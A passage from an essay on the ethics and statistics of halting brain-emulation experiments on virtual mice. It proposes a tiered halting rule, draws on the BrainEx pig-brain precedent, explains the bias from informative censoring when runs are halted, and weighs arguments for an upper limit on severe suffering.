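A simple equation describes the fading. If x₀ is the strength of the pattern when a puff ends, its strength t seconds later is:

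x(t) = x₀ exp(−t/τ)

Here τ is the time the pattern takes to fall to about 37% of its starting strength. The researchers could reproduce ketamine's effect on the pattern by shortening τ alone.

Suppose puffs come every three seconds, each one moves the pattern 30% of the way from its current strength to its maximum, and τ is 15 seconds. The pattern reaches 30% of its maximum after the first puff, 57% after the third and 69% after the eighth. If τ is one second, the pattern has almost vanished when the next puff arrives, and it never rises much above 31%.

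### Is the gap long enough to act in?

In an emulation, a computer could detect the first response and pause the run before most of the second phase. But nobody knows whether the first 200 milliseconds feel neutral. Ketamine's effect suggests that the displeasure depends on the persistent activity, but it doesn't show when the displeasure starts.

The first response is also a poor alarm because it still occurs on ketamine, when people hardly mind the puffs. The second may not be specific to bad feelings either. A neutral tone also produced persistent activity in mice, though for a shorter time, and Deisseroth suspects that pleasant experiences produce a similar pattern. An alarm for persistent activity might therefore halt an experiment during a pleasant experience.

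Some emotion researchers doubt that the study measured an emotion. In The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people* (2025), Ralph Adolphs praises the method but asks whether unpleasant pictures, sounds or smells produce the same activity. Joseph LeDoux objects that a mouse's behaviour can't show that it feels what a person feels. Deisseroth replies that the human participants described an emotional response, and that the uncertainty about mice was the reason for studying both species. His reply is convincing for the people, whose reports changed along with their brain activity, but extending it to the mice still depends on an analogy with humans.

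The 200-millisecond gap is therefore a weak basis for a halting rule. It would also add little in this experiment, since the team knows when it is about to deliver a puff. The build-up over several puffs seems more useful. In the invented example, an alarm set at 50% of the maximum would go off after the third puff, and the team could cancel the other five. The team still wouldn't know whether the first three had already caused suffering.

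### Responses short of ending the run

Cancelling the remaining puffs is one of several responses milder than ending the run. The mildest is closer monitoring, which the OECD also recommends for animals with early signs. A team can check an emulation more often and save more checkpoints without disturbing it, but any distress continues in the meantime.

If a stimulus in the experiment is causing the problem, removing it helps. The team can stop a simulated drug, remove a virtual predator or return the mouse to a familiar cage. But this may not stop a seizure, which can sustain itself, and a bad state can outlast its cause, just as the activity continued after the puffs ended.

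A pause stops everything at once. How sure should a team be before it pauses? Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of an unnecessary pause. Pausing is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

p > C / (C + H)

If the harm is 20 times as large as the loss from pausing, the team should pause whenever p exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. The single sign in the table is well above this threshold, since 15% of its alarms are true. But if the 1% rate of distress assumes that emulations can suffer, and the team sees only a 10% chance of that, p falls to about 1.5%. A pause is then worthwhile only if the harm is at least 64 times the loss. So people who disagree about whether software can suffer may still agree to pause if little is lost by pausing.

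Termination is harder to justify as an immediate response. Killing an animal may be the only way to end its pain, but pausing an emulation ends its distress as quickly as terminating it would and leaves the other options open. The main reason to delete a saved state later is that someone might run it again, by mistake or on purpose.

The OECD guidance on animals assigns the decision to a study director, who first consults the other scientists, the veterinarian and an experienced technician. The protocol must also name who may kill an animal. An emulation team can't hold a meeting while a seizure develops, so it should automate the pause and let people decide whether to resume or terminate. At least one of those people should have no stake in the result.

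### Whether a pause does harm

A paused emulation probably can't notice the pause. No computation takes place, so if experience depends on computation, the emulation feels nothing during that time. When the computer resumes from the exact saved state, it computes the same next step as it would have without the pause. This is true only if the virtual body and its surroundings stop too. If the virtual cage kept running for an hour while the brain was paused, an emulated mouse would find that the light, its food and its own position had suddenly changed.

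A pause that never ends, however, has the same effect on the emulation as a painless death. In Live Science, Sandberg says that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and always stops experience and identity irreversibly. A pause needn't do either, as long as someone may eventually resume the run. He suggests that researchers may have a duty to care for damaged human emulations and may not be allowed to switch them off. The case for such a duty is weaker for a mouse if, as many people think, a painless death harms a mouse less than a person. But it still gives a team some reason to set a date for reviewing each saved state.

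Resuming is riskier than pausing, because any distress continues from the same point unless the team changes something. Going back to an earlier checkpoint, as suggested for seizures, erases the emulation's memories of the time in between. Sandberg calls such losses "partial deaths" and thinks they don't seem as bad as ordinary deaths. The loss seems very small for a mouse that forgets ten minutes in a cage.

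Going back removes the memory of suffering but doesn't undo it, much as amnesia removed one patient's memory of his terror during seizures. Reruns to find the cause may also add to the suffering, so that ten reruns of a bad 30 seconds amount to five more minutes of it. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that two identical brains have two streams of experience. By the same reasoning, even exact repeats should count.

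The team could try to repair the saved state instead, for example by lowering the level of a stress peptide before resuming the emulation. If the repair corrects the reading but leaves the cause of the distress in place, it repeats the mistake described in the CAST example. A simulated general anaesthetic might be safer while the team investigates, but only if the emulation contains the receptors and circuits the anaesthetic acts on.

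### The BrainEx precedent

Researchers at Yale have already run an experiment with a prepared response to a sign of possible consciousness, using the brains of dead pigs rather than software. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) connected pig brains from slaughterhouses to a system called BrainEx four hours after death. For six hours, it pumped a blood substitute through the brains at body temperature. The 32 brains treated this way had working blood vessels, active metabolism and less cell death than untreated brains. Some neurons in slices from the treated brains could fire.

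The researchers did not want to restore awareness, so throughout the experiment they used electrodes on the brain's upper surface to watch for organised electrical activity across the brain. They were ready to cool the brain and give anaesthetics if any appeared, but the recordings stayed flat. Stephen Latham, a Yale bioethicist who worked with the team, told Neuroscience News that everyone had agreed in advance not to continue experiments with revived global activity without clear ethical standards and oversight. He said in KQED's *Mind-Blowing Ethical Issues as Brains of Dead Pigs Are Partially Revived* (2019) that they wanted serious ethical guidance before doing an experiment that might evoke consciousness.

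Yale's animal-research committee decided that BrainEx didn't require its oversight because the pigs were already dead. An emulated mouse could similarly fall outside the rules. BrainEx shows that a laboratory in this position can still choose a sign and prepare a response before starting, then monitor the sign continuously, without first settling whether the brain is conscious.

The sign never appeared, so the experiment doesn't show whether cooling and anaesthesia would have acted quickly enough. Vrselja and colleagues say that drugs in the blood substitute may have suppressed activity across the brain. The slices fired after the researchers washed these drugs out. Prevention by the drugs may therefore have been the main safeguard, with monitoring as a backup.

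Later work suggests that the warning sign could appear in a similar experiment. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes isolated pig brains in which alpha or beta waves appeared within 30 minutes of the start of perfusion. The researchers say these waves are considered to represent conscious activity. In four of the five brains without a liver in the circuit, the waves disappeared after three to five hours. With a liver in the circuit, they lasted the full six hours in every brain. The researchers presented this as evidence that the liver protected the brain, although another laboratory had planned to suppress such activity.

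An emulation team couldn't use organised activity as its sign to halt, as the Yale researchers did in BrainEx. They were studying cells and blood vessels, so they could prohibit organised activity with little loss to their research, whereas an emulated mouse is useless without it. The emulation team would have to tell harmful organised activity from the harmless kind, which is much harder than telling activity from a flat line.

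### A worked rule for an emulated mouse

The following example rule is for a six-hour run with a simulated drug. Its thresholds are invented, and no laboratory has tested it. The rule compares each reading with those from reference mice in the same state, such as waking or sleep. It measures drift with the departure score described earlier, calculated for each five-minute window.

| Level | Signs that trigger it | Action |
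| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Watch | One departure score above 9.2; or activity in any region that fades more slowly than in 99% of reference recordings; or any of five chosen neuromodulator readings outside its 99% band for five minutes | The computer saves a checkpoint every simulated minute. The experimenter adds no new drug or stimulus. |
| 2. Remove the cause | Two different kinds of level 1 sign within ten minutes; or a drug that blocks over 70% of D2 dopamine receptors | The experimenter stops the drug or stimulus and returns the mouse to a quiet, familiar cage. |
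| 3. Pause | Growing, synchronised bursts in any region for half a second, in a pattern that matches the start of a seizure; or three departure scores in a row above 9.2; or kappa-receptor activation in the lower accumbens shell above the highest reading from calm mice for ten seconds; or level 2 signs that remain 15 minutes after the action | The computer pauses the brain, body and surroundings and saves the state. A named person outside the project must approve any resumption. |
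| 4. Consider termination | The same level 3 sign returns in two reruns from earlier checkpoints, despite attempts to correct the cause | An independent reviewer decides whether to end the run for good and whether to delete the saved states. |

Level 1 will probably be triggered in most harmless runs, which is acceptable because it requires so little. Level 2 requires two mild signs to agree, or one specific reason for concern. At level 3, a single strong sign is enough, since the emulation could go through the frightening part of a seizure before a second sign appears. Three high departure scores also justify pausing to check, because they indicate lasting drift.

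The seizure alarm needs the most testing. If it checks every half second, it makes 43,200 checks in six simulated hours. To interrupt no more than 5% of harmless runs, it could give a false alarm only about once in 840,000 independent checks. If about 60 harmless runs in a row produced no false alarm, the team could be 95% confident that the alarm interrupts fewer than 5% of such runs. The team would have to run this test on the mouse emulation itself, since the false alarm rate may differ in another model.

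In the invented sleep-drug experiment, the fall in serotonin triggers level 1 because the reading is low for a waking mouse. Activity in the hippocampus then begins to fade too slowly, which is a second kind of sign, so the experimenter stops the drug. The bursts keep growing, and once they have matched the start of a seizure for half a simulated second, the computer pauses the run.

The experimenter now has as long as she needs to examine the saved state. She finds no impossible values in it, and the outside reviewer lets her resume from a checkpoint from before the serotonin fell, this time without the drug. If the bursts don't return, the drug is the likely cause. If they do, she has to suspect the model itself, and a second failed correction sends the case to level 4.

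## What early halts cost the science

Halting a run early may spare an emulated mouse a seizure, but the experimenter loses the observations she would have made in the rest of the run. If she has to halt many runs, she can draw the wrong conclusion from the ones that finish. Some experiments become impossible, and she learns less about whether the warning signs work.

### Why the completed runs mislead

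Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team tests a simulated drug on an emulated mouse in 100 runs. Without intervention, 40 of the runs would end in a seizure. The halting rule stops 30 of those 40 and, by mistake, 3 of the other 60.

| | Would end in a seizure | Would not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halted | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Completed | 10 | 57 | 67 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The team has lost the endings of a third of its runs. To get 100 completed runs, it would have to start about 150, and the rule would miss about five more seizures in the extra 50. The OECD lists the "potential loss of valuable data" among the things to weigh before killing an animal. It also says a study should end early once it has met its objectives or clearly can't meet them, so some early halts don't harm the science.

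The bias in the remaining runs is a bigger problem. Only 10 of the 67 completed runs (15%) ended in a seizure, although the true rate is 40%. A team that analysed only completed runs would report that the drug is much safer than it is.

Statisticians call a run censored if observation stops before the outcome. Censoring does little harm when it is unrelated to the outcome. If a power cut had stopped 33 runs at random, about 27 of the other 67 would have ended in a seizure, which is still 40%. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that standard methods rely on this, because they assume that people who leave a study are as likely to have the event later as people who stay.

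Informative censoring breaks that assumption, for example when patients leave a drug trial because they are getting worse. A good halting rule breaks it too. In the example, 91% of the halted runs would have ended in a seizure, while 15% of the completed runs did.

More runs don't remove the bias. With 10,000 runs, about 6,700 would finish and 1,000 of those would end in a seizure, still 15%. The margin of error would shrink from about nine percentage points to less than one, so the team would become more confident in the wrong figure.

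Holman, Piper and colleagues (2016), in *Where Have All the Rodents Gone?*, simulated experiments comparing eight treated animals with eight untreated ones, where the treatment had no effect. About 5% of the experiments found an effect by chance. Losing three animals at random didn't change this false-positive rate, but removing the three that most undermined the expected result raised it to 23%. Larger groups helped if only three animals were missing, but if a fifth were missing, experiments with larger groups still overestimated the effect. A halting rule also removes a share of the runs rather than a fixed number, although it doesn't pick them to support a hypothesis.

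Halting early can even hide a real effect, as happens in cancer research. Laboratories graft human tumours onto mice and, for ethical reasons, remove a mouse from the study when its tumour reaches a set size. Untreated mice tend to reach the limit first, so the untreated mice that remain have unusually small tumours. Martin, Aarons and Yates (2016), in *Accounting for dropout in xenografted tumour efficacy studies*, simulated 72 mice with a tumour limit of 2.5 grams. By day 17, only 8 of the 24 untreated mice remained, compared with 19 of the 24 on the higher dose.

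| Average tumour size on day 17 | Untreated | Lower dose | Higher dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 4.90 g | 1.91 g | 0.68 g |
| Mice still in the study | 1.56 g | 1.18 g | 0.80 g |

The lower dose actually made tumours 61% smaller, but among the remaining mice the difference was only 24% and was not significant in a standard test.

### Counting a halted run as a seizure

The OECD's convention for toxicity tests is to count animals that staff kill humanely as deaths caused by the dose. If the emulation team likewise counts all 33 halted runs as seizures and adds the 10 it observed, it gets 43%, close to the true 40%.

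The convention works here because 30 of the 33 alarms were right. It works badly for a sign with many false alarms, such as the single sign in the previous section, which appeared in 90 of 100 distressed runs but also in 495 harmless ones. Counting every halt as distress would give a distress rate of 595 in 10,000, or about 6%, when the true rate is 1%. Leaving out the halted runs would give about 0.1%. The convention suits animals that are close to death better than emulations that a team halts at the first sign of trouble.

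Counting every halted run as a seizure can make a harmless drug look dangerous. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs would have seizures with or without the drug, but the drug makes harmless bursts more common, so the rule halts 20% of the seizure-free runs instead of 5%. The team would count 36 seizures with the drug and 24 without it. The bursts fail Prentice's capture condition because they indicate a different seizure risk in each group.

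A more cautious team would report two figures. *Survival Analysis Part IV* suggests analysing the data under a best case and a worst case. The seizure rate is 10% if none of the halted runs would have ended in a seizure, and 43% if all of them would have. The true rate must lie between the two, but that range is wide, and the method works best when few cases are missing.

Halts can be analysed differently depending on their cause. *Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine in a Preclinical Model*, a study of breast cancer in mice, counted most humane killings as deaths. But it treated a mouse as censored if staff killed it because a tumour still below the size limit interfered with walking. An emulation team could count a halt for bursts as a seizure and treat a halt for a faulty virtual leg as censored. It should set these categories before the first run so that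 it can't sort the halts to suit its hypothesis.

If the team knows how accurate the alarm is, it can correct the estimate. Let p be the true seizure rate. The rule halts 75% of the runs that would end in a seizure and 5% of the others, so:

share of runs halted = 0.75p + 0.05(1 − p)

With 33% of runs halted, the estimated share of harmful runs, p, is 40%, which is correct. But if the rule halted 15% of harmless runs, the same 33% would mean that p was only 30%. The team can learn the rule's error rates only from runs that nobody halted, so each halt leaves it with less of the data it needs to correct its estimate.

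*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes another correction, which gives extra weight to patients who stay in a study but resemble those who left. If a rule halted three of every four runs with bursts, the team could count the fourth run four times. This correction doesn't work if the rule halts every run with bursts, because no completed run is left to represent them.

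The team can also use what it recorded before each halt. Martin and colleagues fitted tumour growth equations to all the measurements from their simulated mice, including mice that had left the study. The simplest version estimated the average untreated tumour at 3.19 grams. The true average was 4.90 grams, and the mice still in the study averaged only 1.56. A version that also modelled why mice left did best. However, Martin and colleagues had generated the data with the same growth equations. An emulation team would have to work out how small bursts turn into seizures, and a wrong equation could introduce another bias.

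Readers can't judge these corrections unless the team reports its halts. *Statistical practice and transparent reporting in the neurosciences* found that in 60% of articles on animal movement experiments, reviewers couldn't tell whether any animals had died or left the study. A computer can log every halt and the reason for it, so an emulation team would have little excuse for not reporting them.

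### Trying out earlier endpoints on old data

Researchers can use records from past experiments to check how an earlier endpoint would have changed a study's conclusions, without harming more animals. *Exploration of refined humane endpoints for melioidosis in BALB/c mice* (Harris, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) did this for a bacterial infection that can return after treatment. It used the records of 556 mice from four studies to work out what would have happened under 66 alternative endpoints, which combined weight-loss limits between 20% and 30% with different limits on a score for visible illness.

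In one study, mice on the antibiotic finafloxacin survived significantly longer than mice on co-trimoxazole. The difference was still clear with a weight-loss limit of 25% (P < 0.001, meaning that equally good drugs would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand studies), but it was no longer significant with a limit of 20%. The paper gives P = 0.083 in one place and P = 0.184 in another for the 20% limit, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The stricter limit mainly shortened survival in the finafloxacin group, presumably because it removed mice that would have lived longer despite losing weight.

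An earlier endpoint could also produce a significant result where the original endpoint had not. In one comparison, the P value fell from 0.206 to 0.003 when mice were removed from the study at a lower illness score.

Harris and colleagues recommend ending the experiment for any mouse that has lost 25% of its weight or whose illness score has averaged at least 5 over 48 hours. This rule would have applied to every mouse that died or reached the old endpoint, and to about 7% of the others. It would have prevented a median of 21 "sign-days" per mouse, equivalent to a week at an illness score of 3.

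The perfect catch rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the new rule is stricter than the old one. Only 13 of the mice had died of the infection before staff could act. Staff had killed another 145 at the old endpoint, so the researchers were mostly comparing one humane endpoint with another. They also tested the new rule on the same mice they had used to choose it. A borderline difference between finafloxacin and doxycycline was no longer statistically significant at limits of 23% and 27%, on either side of the recommended limit.

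An earlier endpoint may also improve the data. In one study, some very ill mice had the bacteria in their urine. If these mice reinfected their cage mates, the researchers could mistake this for a failure of the treatment.

An emulation team could copy this method, although no source proposes it for emulations. The team would complete many runs of a present-day model that almost certainly feels nothing, then apply different halting thresholds to the records and check which conclusions still held.

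### When the warning sign is what researchers want to study

SciTechDaily reports that the team behind the Fugaku mouse cortex model wants to study how seizures spread and hopes to find early signs of neurological disorders, and that such studies used to need real tissue. If a rule halted every run half a second into a seizure, the team could still learn where seizures begin and what provokes them, but not how they spread or whether a drug can end one under way. No statistical correction would help, because none of the runs would include the rest of the seizure.

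Chronic pain and depression are harder still to study under such a rule because they are lasting states. A team could see how an injury changes the activity of pain circuits in the first few seconds, but to test a treatment for chronic pain, it needs an emulation that has been in pain for some time. The rule in the worked example pauses a run after ten seconds of unusually strong kappa-receptor activation, so if chronic pain involves such activation, the team might never get an emulation to treat.

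Animal researchers can sometimes study an earlier stage of a disease instead of waiting for the animals to die. Norecopa's *Humane endpoints* lists such alternatives, including one for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells that control movement. In mice with the disease, researchers can look for a decline in how well they move, for example with a running wheel in the cage.

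Olsson, Nicol and colleagues write in *From Unpleasant to Unbearable* that severe depression and anxiety have no comparable early endpoint, probably because their causes are less well understood. They still argue that scientists can study severe pain without causing it, by combining new methods for studying molecules, cells and tissues. They invite critics to supply counterexamples but don't describe an experiment that would replace a test of a treatment for lasting pain, so for now their claim is largely undemonstrated.

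Building an emulation that can't feel pain would have scientific drawbacks too. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that creates an emulated human called Emma, and argues that disabling her pain centre from the start would probably impair her ability to function. In a pain study, it would also remove what the researchers wanted to study.

### What a team can recover from a saved state

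An emulation team has one advantage over an animal laboratory, because a halted run leaves a complete copy of the brain. The team can use the copy in several ways, with different risks:

| Method | What the team could learn | Does it recreate the risk? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect the saved state without running it | Where inhibition was weak, or which chemical levels were abnormal | Almost certainly not |
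| Rerun the emulation from a checkpoint with one parameter changed | Whether the change prevents the seizure | Yes, whenever the change fails |
| Run one circuit on its own | How bursts grow inside that circuit | Probably less, depending on the circuit's size |

Inspecting the saved state means reading stored numbers. The team could add up the excitatory and inhibitory connections to each neuron in the hippocampus and find a patch where inhibition had weakened. This might explain the bursts, but it wouldn't show how the run would have ended.

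The team might then try to calculate how the halted run would have ended. A rough equation for the average firing rate, such as the one for the branching ratio, seems safe because it contains almost nothing of the mouse. But calculating every neuron's activity spike by spike is another way of running the emulation.

Rerunning an emulation with a change tests that change directly, but one rerun is rarely enough, because small differences soon alter the activity of the whole brain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the seizure rate from 40% to 20%, a team needs about 80 runs with the change and 80 without. If nobody halted them, about 48 of those 160 runs would end in a seizure. If a rule stopped three-quarters of those 48 in time, about 12 seizures would still occur.

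Running a circuit alone is more promising. The team could copy the hippocampus out of the saved state and feed it the input it received during the run. If suffering depends on activity across many parts of the brain, a hippocampus alone is much less likely to suffer than a whole mouse. Researchers already study epilepsy in small pieces of tissue.

The drawback is that recorded input doesn't react to what the hippocampus does. In a whole brain, bursts can leave the hippocampus, excite other regions and come back stronger. The isolated copy lacks these loops, so the team might see how a seizure starts but miss what keeps it going. Adding the neighbouring regions would restore the loops, but also some of the risk of suffering. Nobody knows how large a circuit has to be before it can suffer. A small one could answer many questions about how seizures begin, but probably few about chronic pain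 or depression, which seem to involve much more of the brain.

### If halting sends the work back to living mice

IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of a talk by Sandberg, calls a perfect emulation "the ideal lab animal". If a strict halting rule makes emulations useless for studying seizures, laboratories may keep using living mice, which almost certainly can suffer.

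Suppose a laboratory could induce seizures either in 50 living mice or in 50 runs of an emulation that has a 10% chance of being able to suffer as much as a mouse. The emulated seizures would cause as much expected suffering as seizures in five living mice. A halting rule that sent the laboratory back to living mice would increase expected suffering tenfold. Delay also harms people with epilepsy or chronic pain who are waiting for better treatments.

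Emulations are easy to copy, so a laboratory that would have used 50 mice might run 5,000 emulated seizures. If each emulated seizure carries a tenth of the expected suffering of a real one, those runs carry as much as 500 real seizures. Replacing animals with emulations reduces suffering only if researchers don't then run far more experiments. They could limit the number of risky runs as well as halt some of them.

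Teams may also halt experiments too rarely. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* points out that Emma's makers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering rather than suffering itself. A laboratory that loses data with every pause has a similar incentive to choose an alarm that seldom goes off.

### A limit that no benefit can override

The OECD tells experimenters to minimise suffering as far as they can without compromising the scientific objectives. If an objective requires severe suffering, this rule sets no upper limit on it. Olsson and colleagues argue that there should be a limit, whatever the expected benefit.

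Denmark has limited how much animals may suffer in experiments since 1993. Its law says that they may not experience strong pain, other intense suffering or intense anxiety. The authorities have rejected proposals for poisoning studies with death as the endpoint and for experiments that induce learned helplessness, a state in which an animal stops trying to escape. The European Union's 2010 directive bans severe suffering that is likely to last and that researchers can't relieve, but lets member states make exceptions for scientific reasons. No member state had notified the European Commission of an exception by July 2019. The United States has no upper limit on how much animals may suffer in experiments.

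The moral argument begins with the claim that severe suffering differs in kind from milder suffering. Someone with flu can still enjoy the radio, but in severe suffering, Olsson and colleagues say, the bad experience takes over attention, normal life stops and the individual may never fully recover. Some people conclude that it is wrong to deliberately put an animal in that state, whatever the benefit.

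A ban can also appeal to people who judge actions only by their results. Scientists who are allowed to cause severe suffering for a good enough reason will often persuade themselves that they have one, but if it is banned, they will usually find another way. Olsson and colleagues compare this with torture. Someone might approve of torture in an imaginary case where it saved many lives, yet support a total ban because allowing it in practice would lead to a great deal of needless torture. As an example of how researchers can do without the worst outcomes, they describe how American regulators began approving drugs during the AIDS epidemic based on blood tests instead of waiting to see how many patients died.

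These arguments may apply even more strongly to emulations. A laboratory could copy an emulated mouse in severe pain a thousand times and leave the copies running overnight. Each extra run would seem trivial compared with a possible cure, and the people judging whether it was worthwhile would be the ones who wanted the result.

The case against a limit is also serious. Lawmakers wrote these bans for animals that almost certainly suffer. If an emulation has a 10% chance of being able to suffer, an experiment on it probably harms nobody, but a ban would delay treatment for patients whom chronic pain certainly harms. Their suffering can be severe, and it's not obvious why suffering that researchers might cause should outweigh suffering that they fail to relieve. The practical argument for a ban depends on scientists finding other methods, and nobody has shown that they can for lasting pain or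 depression. Permanent damage is part of what makes severe suffering so bad in an animal, but it matters less if a team can restore the emulation from an earlier checkpoint.

The last point is the weakest, because restoring an emulation doesn't undo what it went through. The worry that halts would send work back to living mice is also weaker where the law protects mice from the same experiment. Danish law doesn't let laboratories cause severe, lasting pain in mice, so banning it in emulations wouldn't move those experiments to mice. United States law might allow them, and a ban that covered only emulations could then move the suffering to mice, which are more likely to feel it.

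A limit on severe, lasting states seems justified for an emulation detailed enough to replace a mouse. The detail that makes such an emulation useful for studying chronic pain is also the main reason to think it might feel pain. Under this limit, a team that wanted to keep an emulated mouse in severe pain for weeks would have to work with isolated circuits instead, and some of its questions would go unanswered. For brief or mild states, it makes more sense to weigh possible suffering against scientific value, and a team might reasonably let a few seconds of doubtful activity continue to save an important result.
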